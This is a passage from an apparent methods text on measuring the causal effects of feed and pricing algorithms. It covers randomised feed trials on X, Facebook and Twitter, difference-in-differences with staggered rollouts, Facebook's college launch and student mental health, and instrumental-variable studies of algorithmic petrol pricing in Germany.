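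They argue that GPT-4o needn't imitate people perfectly. If it likes too many angry posts, it does so equally in accounts with the original and the altered profile, so subtracting one group's results from the other's removes the bias. That works for a constant bias, but less well if the model's behavior changes how strongly X responds to a profile. The bias can also affect the figures in the table, because the algorithmic feed learns from what each account likes. All the accounts were new, and X may rely more on a profile when an account has little history. The accounts recorded only what X showed them, so finding out whether seeing more toxic posts changes anyone's opinions requires experiments on real users.

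## Switching a feed algorithm on or off for randomly chosen users

To find out whether a feed algorithm affects people's politics, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't. Twitter (now X) let users switch from the ranked feed to a chronological one, so its records already covered both groups. The easiest study would compare them and adjust for known differences.

### Measuring four Twitter features with and without randomisation

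*Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) tested whether comparing users who chose different settings can replace an experiment. It covered four Twitter features that users could turn off: the ranked feed, personalised push notifications, personalised emails and a filter that hides low-quality notifications. Twitter had run a randomised trial of each, with millions of users. The control group never got the feature. The treatment group got it by default, and between 1% and 10% opted out.

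The researchers then ignored the control group and compared the people who kept each feature with those who turned it off, which is all an outsider with ordinary records could do. They tried a raw comparison and three adjustments. One matched people who were alike on three yes-or-no characteristics. Another predicted each person's behaviour from twelve characteristics, including account age, follower count and several privacy settings. The third gave more weight to the people who turned the feature off but most resembled those who kept it.

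All four methods did badly on all four features. The trials showed that the ranked feed and both kinds of notification increased the time people spent on Twitter, while all the comparisons without the control group showed a decrease. For the filter, which should reduce how often people block strangers, the comparisons got the direction right but overstated the effect by a factor of 2.5 to 5. The weighting passed the standard check, because the two groups then looked alike on almost all twelve characteristics, so a researcher without the trial would have had no warning that the answer was wrong.

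Selection bias can flip the sign of the estimated effect, as it did in the ventilator example. In an invented trial, Twitter offers the ranked feed to 1,000 random users and withholds it from another 1,000. In the first group, 900 people keep it and spend 31 minutes a day on Twitter, while 100 enthusiasts turn it off and spend 50. The second group has about the same mix, with 900 ordinary users who spend 28 minutes a day without ranking and 100 enthusiasts who spend 50. Ranking therefore adds 3 minutes a day for the people who keep it, but comparing the 900 with the 100 in the first group would suggest that it reduces use by 19 minutes a day.

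Milli and colleagues suggest that people who opt out may be heavy users of this kind, or people who prefer an unranked feed and use Twitter more once they have it. They see a deeper difficulty in that an adjustment works only if the researcher has accounted for every confounder, yet platforms give users choices partly because nobody has a good model of what each user wants.

### When people don't use the feed they get

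People randomly assigned a feature may not use it. Dropping the 100 opt-outs from the invented trial because they never used the ranked feed would bias the estimate, since it would compare 900 ordinary users with a control group that still includes its enthusiasts. The estimated effect would be 31 − 30.2, or 0.8 minutes.

The usual solution is to compare the two groups as randomly assigned, regardless of what their members did afterwards. Statisticians call the difference the intention-to-treat effect (ITT). Users offered the ranked feed, including the 100 who refused it, average 32.9 minutes a day, and users in the control group average 30.2.

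ITT = 32.9 − 30.2 = 2.7 minutes

effect on those who kept the feed = ITT / share who kept it = 2.7 / 0.9 = 3 minutes

The first figure measures the effect of a platform making ranking the default, and the second measures the effect of ranking on the people who use it. The division is valid only if the offer doesn't affect people who turn the feature off. Random assignment is then an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects the outcome only by changing use of the system.

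Milli and colleagues describe a case in which this condition would fail. Suppose a platform suggests friends to new users, and some of them later switch the suggestions off. Unlike people who never got suggestions, they may already have made enough friends through them to stay on the platform. The feature's effect would then outlast their use of it. Milli and colleagues did not expect such lasting effects in their own four trials, but these effects turned out to matter a great deal for political opinions on X.

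### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The best-known trial of a whole feed took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election. Andrew Guess and a large team of academics worked with Meta, which showed a random group of consenting users the newest posts first and kept the other participants on the ranked feed. The researchers detected no effect on political attitudes. They got the same result when they showed people less content from politically like-minded sources and when they reduced reshared posts, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess.

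In the Facebook trial, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which seemed to show that Facebook's algorithm protects users from misinformation. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the ranked feed was not the usual one. During the trial, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and his co-authors did not report these changes.

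Using a separate dataset released by Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency measures caused this entire drop and were in force throughout the trial, then without them the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78% of the chronological feed's, and the gap would shrink from 41% to 22%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began on election day, nearly six weeks into the trial. Bagchi and colleagues also measured untrustworthiness by the ratings of news outlets, whereas the trial used reports against the people who posted, and they concede that a surge of election rumours could have affected their estimate.

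Guess and his co-authors had written in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection that the system changed while they were measuring it. The random assignment is still sound, so the trial correctly measured how a chronological feed compared with Facebook's ranking as it ran that autumn. It can't show how a chronological feed compares with Facebook's ordinary ranking, and outsiders can't work this out because Meta has not published the timing and effect of most of the changes.

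The objection weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. If the emergency measures affected the comparison at all, they made the two feeds differ more than usual in untrustworthy content, yet users' attitudes still did not differ.

The chronological feed is also a questionable comparison. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election?* points out that the internal Facebook documents leaked by Frances Haugen never mention it as a reasonable alternative. Part of the reason is that the posts available to each user make sense only if something ranks them. A chronological feed is easy to define and test, but a company that dropped its current algorithm would more likely replace it with another one.

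### Switching X's algorithm on as well as off

The Meta trial only switched ranking off, for people who had been using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also switched it on. In 2023 anyone on X could choose between the ranked and the chronological feed, so they could run the study without X's cooperation by paying people to use one or the other.

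The polling company YouGov recruited active American users of X in July 2023. Of these, 6,043 completed a first survey, and 4,965 completed a second about seven weeks later. At the start, 76% were using X's default ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had been using. This produced two trials, one that switched the algorithm on for about half of the 1,206 chronological users and one that switched it off for about half of the 3,759 others.

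| Outcome after seven weeks | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users who switched on | Change | Algorithm users who stayed | Algorithm users who switched off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | 43.3% | 44.3% | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | 23.4% | 22.4% | −1.0 |
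| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | 41.0% | 40.2% | −0.8 |
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | 80.5% | 78.9% | −1.6 |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | 9.8% | 10.0% | +0.2 |

All the changes from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none from switching it off are. The issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 8.7 points for the first one. But when Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, it moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. A change that large would arise by chance about four times in 1,000. Combining the questions also deals with the problem of multiple tests.

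The algorithm did not change which party people identified with, or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too fixed to change in a few weeks. The people whose opinions did shift seem to have been mostly Republicans and independents, though the sample is too small to be sure.

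As in the Twitter trials, some people didn't use the feed they were paid to use. About 85% said they had complied always or most of the time, and the figure was 89% among those who let the researchers observe their settings through a browser extension. The changes in the table are intention-to-treat effects, so the people who ignored their assignment dilute them. If 15% of each group used the opposite feed, then 85% of one group and 15% of the other had the algorithm, a difference of 70 points. Using the algorithm would then change the first outcome by 4.7/0.7, or about 6.7 points. Gauthier and colleagues made a more careful adjustment and describe the results as very similar to the unadjusted ones.

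People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than the others (22.7% against 20.9%). The researchers checked how much the dropouts could have changed the results and found that the conclusions held.

### Why the effect may have lasted

The researchers had some participants save the first 100 posts of each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33% and 32%. News organisations supplied 11.3% of the posts in the ranked feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27.3% and 21.5%. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Artificial accounts on X showed a similar tilt towards conservative posts a year later.

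People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. The researchers isolated the effect of these follows by looking at participants' chronological feeds, which show only accounts that a person follows. The share of posts from conservative accounts in these feeds was 9 percentage points (60%) higher among people who had switched the algorithm on than among those who had stayed chronological. They would therefore still see those posts if they later turned the algorithm off. People who had used the algorithm for years had presumably followed such accounts since long before the trial, which would explain why switching it off changed so little.

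New follows probably explain only part of the change in opinions. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, less than the shift in any of the three opinions in the table. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them, and others may have changed their minds because of posts from accounts they didn't follow.

The asymmetry could also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed react differently to the same posts. They were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, the results held, but the reweighting could not account for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, that might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it. The failures of adjustment on Twitter are a reason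 to take this possibility seriously.

Even if X's algorithm only promotes what users respond to, as the company could say, it would still have had an effect, as the channel for an existing incentive. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi similarly describes the shift in opinions as a by-product of ranking for engagement, which in that setting happened to favour conservative posts. An earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite gives this some support, since it found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

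### What an off-switch trial leaves out

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare trials that switch a feature off to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing.

The argument is easier to follow with two feeds in the notation, the one a person had before the trial and the one they have during it. For a long-time user of the algorithm, the total effect splits into two parts:

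Y(on, on) − Y(off, off) = { Y(on, on) − Y(on, off) } + { Y(on, off) − Y(off, off) }

An off-switch trial estimates the first part, the effect of having the algorithm now. The trial can't detect the second part, the effect of past exposure that remains after the algorithm is switched off, because everyone in the trial has the same kind of history with it.

On the first outcome in the X table, the first part is 43.3 − 44.3, or about −1 point, which chance could easily produce. Calculating the second part requires knowing what these people would think if they had never used the algorithm. The nearest substitute is the 37.8% among people who had avoided it and went on avoiding it, which makes the second part 44.3 − 37.8, or 6.5 points. Some of this must be selection bias if people who avoid the algorithm have different politics to begin with. But switching the algorithm on moved people who had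 avoided it by 4.7 points in seven weeks, so a good part of the 6.5 points could be a lasting effect.

Too little data doesn't explain the off-switch result either. Its margin of error is roughly plus or minus 2 points, so a full reversal of the 4.7-point shift is very unlikely.

This may explain why the Meta trial found no change in attitudes, as Gauthier and colleagues propose. Other explanations remain, since Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different algorithms, owners and users. Nobody has published a trial that switched Facebook's ranking on for people who had been using the site without it. Gauthier and colleagues find some support in experiments where people left Facebook, though leaving removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving before the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, but by too little to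 meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

For a regulator who wants platforms to offer a chronological feed, the relevant result is the one from switching the algorithm off, which suggests that existing users' opinions would change little in the first weeks. That result is much less useful to a court that wants to know whether years of ranking shaped those opinions. A platform could come closer to answering the court's question by randomly assigning new accounts to one feed or the other from their first day. Outsiders would struggle to run this experiment because people who have never used a ranked feed are increasingly rare.

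### Changing the kind of posts instead of the algorithm

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once. On X, it removes entertainment and posts by activists and brings back news, so opposing effects could cancel out and produce a null result. Other researchers have left the platform's algorithm running and changed only one kind of post.

For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed before it appears. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed a ten-day trial. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days. After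 that, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others. Each of these two groups had its own control group.

People who saw fewer flagged posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers calculate that each shift equals about three years of the long-term change in American partisan hostility. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but the two trials moved people in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused the shifts. The researchers measured opinions only a day after the trials ended, so they don't know how long the change lasts.

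The trial shows that this kind of post affects people, but not that X's algorithm increased the number they saw. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds before any change, and a chronological feed might have contained as many. The artificial accounts on X saw about a third more polarising posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which suggests the algorithm does increase the number, but that study defined such posts differently.

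These trials can also help separate what a feed shows people from what they want. A platform's records mix the two, as YouTube viewing logs do. If a trial moves hostile posts far down the feed, people who want them will scroll until they find them or lose interest in the site, while people who were only reacting to what they saw will reply to something else.

Piccardi and colleagues left the demoted posts in the feed for anyone who scrolled far enough, and people still saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. Daily visits hardly changed (1.49, against 1.53 in the control group), and likes and reposts did not differ significantly. So most of these people were not determined to find hostile posts. But most also didn't notice that anything was missing, so this is a weak test of what they would have done if they had known. The small differences in likes and reposts all suggested that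 hostile posts attract more engagement, and a larger trial might confirm that.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer trial, which randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. It ran on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also demoted insults and outrage. The others added news from credible outlets, or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes about them.

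Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. The ranking that also demoted insults and the one that added news each had a significant effect individually. The trial found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

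Under the changed rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X's own ranking already maximized time on the platform, changing it should have reduced that time. An earlier field experiment that Stray and colleagues cite found that toxic posts attract more engagement, so companies have some commercial reason to show them, though they seem to lose little by showing fewer. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes.

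The researchers needed only a browser extension, so they could run these trials without a platform's permission. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, presents this as a way to run experiments that platforms rarely agree to. However, the extensions worked only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media on their phones. The researchers could also see only the posts that each platform had already selected.

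## Staggered rollouts and how to compare early with late adopters

Landlords and employers rarely let anyone assign their software at random, but they don't all adopt it at once. Some buy a system in 2016, some in 2019 and some never. In a staggered rollout like this, an auditor can compare changes in outcomes among those who have adopted the system with changes among those who haven't.

The basic method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in a group that got the system minus the change in a group that did not. In the invented city, large landlords with pricing software charge $1,840 a month and small landlords without it charge $1,500. Suppose that a year earlier, before anyone had the software, they charged $1,760 and $1,460. Then

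effect = (1,840 − 1,760) − (1,500 − 1,460) = 80 − 40 = $40

This is the true effect on the landlords who use the software. The $300 of selection bias drops out because the two groups already differed by $300 a year earlier, and the auditor doesn't need to know why.

The method depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that the two groups' average rents would have changed by the same amount without the software:

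E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | users] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | non-users]

Nobody can check this assumption directly, because we can't observe what the users' later rents would have been without the software. The auditor also has to assume that landlords didn't change their rents in anticipation of adopting it.

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) warn in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* that trends that are parallel in one unit may not be parallel in another. The small landlords' $40 rise was 2.7%. If large landlords would also have raised rents by 2.7% without the software, their rents would have gone up by $48, and the software's effect is $32.

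The usual check is an event study, which repeats the calculation for every year before and after adoption, always measuring from the last year before it. The estimates for earlier years should be close to zero, because the system wasn't there yet. Baker and colleagues show that passing this check can mean little, using the example of Medicaid, America's public health insurance for people on low incomes, which some states expanded in 2014. Between 2013 and 2014, deaths per 100,000 adults under 65 rose by 3.7 in those states and by 6.3 in states that had not expanded it by 2019, an estimated effect of −2.6. None of the estimates for the years before 2014 differed significantly from zero, which many researchers would take as support for parallel trends. But those estimates averaged about 2.3, which is larger than all but one of the estimated effects after 2014. The data were too noisy to rule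 out a difference in trends big enough to matter.

### How early adopters spoil the comparison

When units adopted a system on many different dates, researchers traditionally ran a single regression, known as two-way fixed effects. It gives each unit and each year its own constant, and estimates one number for the effect of having the system. This works if the effect is the same for every unit and never changes, but it can fail badly if the effect grows over time.

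Suppose rents in another invented city would stay at 100 for three years without pricing software. Equal numbers of landlords adopt it in year 2 and in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters (software from year 2) | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Late adopters (software from year 3) | 100 | 100 | 110 |

The software raises rents by 10 in a landlord's first year with it and by 30 in the second. The true effects are therefore 10 and 30 for early adopters and 10 for late adopters, an average of 16.7.

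Between years 1 and 2, early adopters' rents rise by 10 and late adopters' rents don't change, so the difference is 10, which is the correct effect. Between years 2 and 3, the late adopters get the software, and the regression uses the early adopters as the control group because they already have it. Late adopters' rents rise by 10 and early adopters' by 20, so the difference is −10. The regression averages the two differences and gets an effect of zero, although the software raised every landlord's rent.

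Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the regression's estimate is always a weighted average of two-group comparisons like these. His decomposition lets an auditor see how much of an estimate comes from comparisons that use earlier adopters as controls. If the early adopters' rents had stayed at 110 in year 3, the second comparison would have been 10 − 0 = 10, and the regression would have been right.

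Another way to see the problem is to look at how much weight the regression gives each true effect. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, gives the formula. The weight depends on whether a group uses the system more or less than its own average and the year's average would predict. Early adopters have the software in two of the three years, and in year 3 everyone has it, so the prediction for them in that year is 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6, which is more than full use. Their actual use of 1 falls short of it, and the weight is negative. The estimate works out as

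(1 × 10) + (−½ × 30) + (½ × 10) = 0

The largest effect in the data therefore counts against the software.

### Callaway and Sant'Anna's solution

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid this by never using a unit that already has the system as a control. In the example, everyone has the software by year 3, so no valid control remains and their method would estimate only the year 2 effect. To estimate the others, the auditor needs landlords who never buy the software. Suppose there is a third group of the same size whose rents are 90 in all three years. The method has four steps:

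1. Sort the adopters into cohorts by the date when they adopted.
2. For each cohort and each later year, measure the change in rent since the last year before adoption.
3. Subtract the change over the same years among landlords who still don't have the software.
4. Average the results.

Steps 2 and 3 give what Callaway and Sant'Anna call a group-time average treatment effect. For the cohort that adopts in year g, the effect in year t is

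ATT(g, t) = E[Y(t) − Y(g−1) | cohort g] − E[Y(t) − Y(g−1) | controls]

The example has three of these. ATT(2, 2) is 110 − 100 = 10, ATT(2, 3) is 130 − 100 = 30, and ATT(3, 3) is 110 − 100 = 10. The controls' rents don't change in any of the three comparisons, and it doesn't matter that they are lower.

The effects can be averaged in several ways, each measuring something different. Counting each landlord's year with the software equally gives 16.7. Averaging within each cohort first, and then across cohorts, gives (20 + 10)/2 = 15, the effect on a typical adopter over the period. Averaging by length of use gives 10 for the first year and 30 for the second, or 20 overall. An auditor should choose one in advance, for the same reason as with the comparison condition. Adding the third group also improves the old regression's estimate, but only from 0 to 10, because the regression then gives no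 weight to the early adopters' second year.

The controls can be units that never adopt or units that haven't adopted yet. Landlords who never buy pricing software may be unusual, such as a charity that lets flats at cost, while those who buy it a year later are probably more like the early buyers. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a 2021 survey, notes that using everyone who hasn't yet adopted gives a larger control group, which may make the estimate more precise. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used this larger group to study open-source projects that took up Cursor, an AI coding tool, at different dates.

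To see how much the choice of method matters, Hull used AI agents to rerun 1,430 published estimates from 116 economics papers. Switching from the old regression to a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's reversed the sign of 14.9% of the estimates, but only 3.9% both changed sign and differed significantly between the two methods. He concludes that the problem may be less serious in practice than in theory. The newer method was also less precise, with standard errors 40% larger on average.

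The evidence is less reassuring for choices made by firms and platforms, the kind of decision at issue here. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, repeated the exercise for business journals, which often study such choices. The sign changed in 25.1% of comparisons, and in 10.2% the two estimates also differed significantly. Reversals were concentrated in studies where units entered and left the data and in studies where every unit eventually adopted. The comparison covers only 28 papers, so a few could account for much of the gap with economics.

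### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best-known staggered rollout in social media research is Facebook's. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread college by college, and admitted the general public in September 2006. Users needed a college email address, so students couldn't join before it reached their college. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008. To protect colleges' privacy, the survey's organisers revealed only the semester in which each college got Facebook, which left four groups of colleges, from spring 2004 to autumn 2005.

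Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.033. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a 2 percentage point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%, or to about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so the figure is the effect on all students at a college, including those who never joined but whose friends did. About 85% of students had an account by September 2005.

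The event study showed no clear difference in trends before Facebook arrived. Afterwards, Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator and three similar ones all showed a growing effect, while the traditional regression showed a fairly flat line. Braghieri and colleagues attribute the flat line to the same bias as in the invented example, since the regression used colleges that already had Facebook as controls for those that had just got it. The newer estimators could follow the effect for only two semesters, because after that every college in the study had Facebook.

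The main objection concerns the order of the rollout, in which Harvard and other elite universities came first and many community colleges came last. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that students in the first group already had worse mental health than those in the last, by about as much as the estimated effect. He argues that this gap makes it harder to believe the groups would have changed in parallel. The result is also statistically significant only when both groups are included. Without the first, the estimate falls to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040.

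Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could bias the estimate downwards, because its students had been exposed longest and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles accepts that this matters for the size of the effect but doubts that the comparison is valid.

A better answer is a second analysis in the original paper, which compares students at the same college in the same survey. In early 2006, a Harvard senior had been exposed to Facebook for more than three semesters and a first-year student for one. Mental health was worse among students with longer exposure. This comparison assumes that the gap between first-years and seniors would otherwise have been similar across colleges, but it doesn't require Harvard and a community college to change in parallel. Together, the two analyses make it likely that Facebook's arrival did some harm, but the 0.085 figure is much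 less certain.

The study estimates the effect of having Facebook compared with not having it, not the effect of a ranking algorithm. In the years when some colleges had Facebook and others didn't, the site offered profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content. Braghieri and colleagues say that their design can't identify the effect of the personalised feed that came later. They suspect that such changes made the harm worse, but a lawyer who wants to blame the algorithm for students' depression would need other evidence, such as a trial that changes only the feed.

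### When the adoption date reflects the incentive

Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator makes the right comparisons, but it still assumes parallel trends. When they applied it to American minimum wages and teenage employment, they found evidence against that assumption and advised readers to treat the results with care. The assumption is especially doubtful for commercial software, because firms choose when to buy it and are likely to buy when their incentive is strongest.

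Suppose a landlord hears that a factory will open nearby and buys pricing software that month. Her rents rise from 100 to 115, as they would have without the software, while rents in other districts stay at 100. Difference-in-differences estimates an effect of 15, but the true effect is zero. The event study would show parallel trends for years and then a jump exactly when the software arrived, so it couldn't reveal that the factory is a confounder.

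Other reasons for buying are less harmful, or at least easier to spot. If a landlord buys the software because her buildings have always been expensive, this causes no bias, because a constant difference drops out. If she buys it after a bad year, when her rents have slipped from 100 to 92, and they simply recover, the software will seem to have raised them by 8. The event study should show this as a fall in rents just before adoption. Early buyers can also gain more from the software than late ones without biasing the estimate, since the estimator measures each cohort separately. The estimate is biased when early buyers' rents would have risen faster even without the software.

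According to Baker and colleagues, if adopters know what would happen without the system and act on it, parallel trends can hold only if outcomes without the system would have stayed constant, apart from changes common to everyone. A landlord doesn't know next year's rents exactly, but she probably knows more about her district than an auditor does.

An auditor can make several checks, each of which catches something the others miss:

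- Examine the trends before adoption, and ask how large a difference in trends would be needed to explain the whole result. If the earlier years are too noisy to rule out a difference of that size, a flat line in the event study means little.
- Compare adopters with similar units nearby. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, compare apartment buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area, so a boom across the whole city affects both groups. A new factory that affects one neighbourhood could still mislead them.
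- Leave out one cohort at a time, as Braghieri and colleagues did, to see whether the result depends on a single group of adopters.
- Run the same analysis on a placebo outcome, which the system can't affect but the rival explanation would. Software for pricing flats shouldn't change the rents of local shops, but a new factory probably would. If shop rents jump at the same date, the software is probably not the main cause.
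- Look for adoption decided elsewhere. A building's management company may introduce software across all its properties for reasons that have nothing to do with one neighbourhood. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore also predict a building's adoption from its manager's use of such software in other metropolitan areas, which serves as an instrumental variable. This removes the local landlord's choice of date, but it fails if the company expanded its use of the software because it expected rents to rise everywhere it operates.

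## Natural experiments: instruments, outages and releases that reach everyone at once

If a landlord buys pricing software because she expects a boom, comparing her rents with other landlords' will mislead an auditor, however carefully the auditor handles the dates. One way around this is to look for a natural experiment, an outside event that changes who uses a system for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A server failure or a decision at a distant head office can be such an event.

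Some events switch a system on or off for everyone they reach. Others only make adoption more likely, and the auditor then uses the event as an instrumental variable, which must meet two conditions:

1. It shifts adoption of the system. The auditor can check this in the data.
2. It has no other connection with the outcome. It doesn't affect the outcome directly, and nothing else drives both. No data can prove this, so the auditor has to argue it from how the event came about.

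Suppose two petrol brands have similar stations. One brand's head office pays for pricing software, and 60% of its stations adopt it. The other's doesn't, and 10% of its stations buy the software themselves. Margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, average 8.9 cents a litre at the first brand and 8.4 at the second. Write Z = 1 for stations whose head office pays and Z = 0 for the rest. Then

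effect = { E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] } / { share adopting if Z = 1 − share adopting if Z = 0 }

= (8.9 − 8.4) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 1 cent per litre

Only half of the first brand's stations adopted the software because of the subsidy, so a 0.5-cent difference across all its stations implies a 1-cent effect on that half. The estimate does not apply to stations that would have bought the software anyway or to those that refused it. The same division gives the effect of a feed on people who keep it, but here nobody randomly assigned which head office would pay.

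If the first brand also renovated its shops that year, and this let every station charge 0.2 cents more, then the software accounts for only 0.3 of the 0.5 cents, and its true effect is 0.6 cents, not 1. The error is larger when the instrument is weak. If the subsidy had raised adoption by 10 points instead of 50, the same renovation would have added 2 cents to the estimate.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

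Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this method to study petrol stations in Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change to a government office, so the economists had prices for every station, but nobody publishes which stations use the software.

The economists inferred that a station had adopted the software from sudden changes in how it set prices. According to a summary by two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, they tracked four markers: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each marker, they used a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter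 if at least two markers changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

The next problem was that a station might adopt because its manager was unusually able or its neighbourhood was changing, and either could also affect margins. The intended instrument was the decision of the brand's headquarters, which can subsidise software or train staff and has little reason to respond to conditions at one station. The economists could not observe that decision either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy.

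Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, in which case they were almost 40% higher than in markets where none did.

These figures changed between drafts of the paper. An early 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors reported 9% and 28%. The December 2020 draft, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020), used three markers instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters.

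| Version | Average rise in margins from adoption | Rise where every station in a small market adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2020 | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| Draft, December 2020 | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Accepted paper, as summarised in 2023 | about 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

Even the last figure isn't quite settled, since the abstract of a talk Ershov gave in July 2024 (MSI, 2024) puts it at 30%. The pattern is the same in every version, so it deserves more confidence than any single percentage.

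### Why stations without rivals matter

The software could have raised margins without weakening competition, by forecasting demand better or spotting changes in wholesale prices sooner. Those improvements would help a station with no rivals as much as any other, but such a station has no competition to weaken. The economists therefore compared stations that were alone in their postcode with the rest. In the December 2020 draft, margins rose by 0.9 cents a litre at adopting stations with competitors and did not change significantly at those without. In two-station markets where both adopted, the rise was 3.2 cents.

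Owners of isolated stations want profit as much as other owners do, and they bought the same kind of software, but their margins did not change. The profit motive alone therefore can't explain why margins rose elsewhere.

It is less clear that the software learned to collude. Software that predicts rivals' prices is useful only to a station that has rivals, so it could raise margins in markets with rivals without any coordination. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows in a model that simple algorithms which respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. Two findings in the 2020 draft fit collusion better. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, as if the algorithms needed time to learn. Stations in those markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of their own,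 which makes undercutting pointless, while their response to price rises didn't change. The delay is harder to explain without learning. Drivers paid more either way, but the difference matters in law, because tacit collusion without communication is legal in most countries.

Because the economists inferred adoption, a brand that began to match rivals' prices faster by some other means could also count as an adopter. The instrument has a similar weakness, because a head office that pays for software may change other things in the same year, like the brand that renovated its shops. The economists used the quality of local broadband as a second instrument, since cloud software needs a fast connection, and got similar but somewhat larger estimates. Broadband has different weaknesses, so the agreement is reassuring. Nobody observed whether competing stations bought from the same supplier, so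 the economists can't tell whether the algorithms learned separately or one supplier's algorithm set prices for both sides.

### When people can refuse the algorithm

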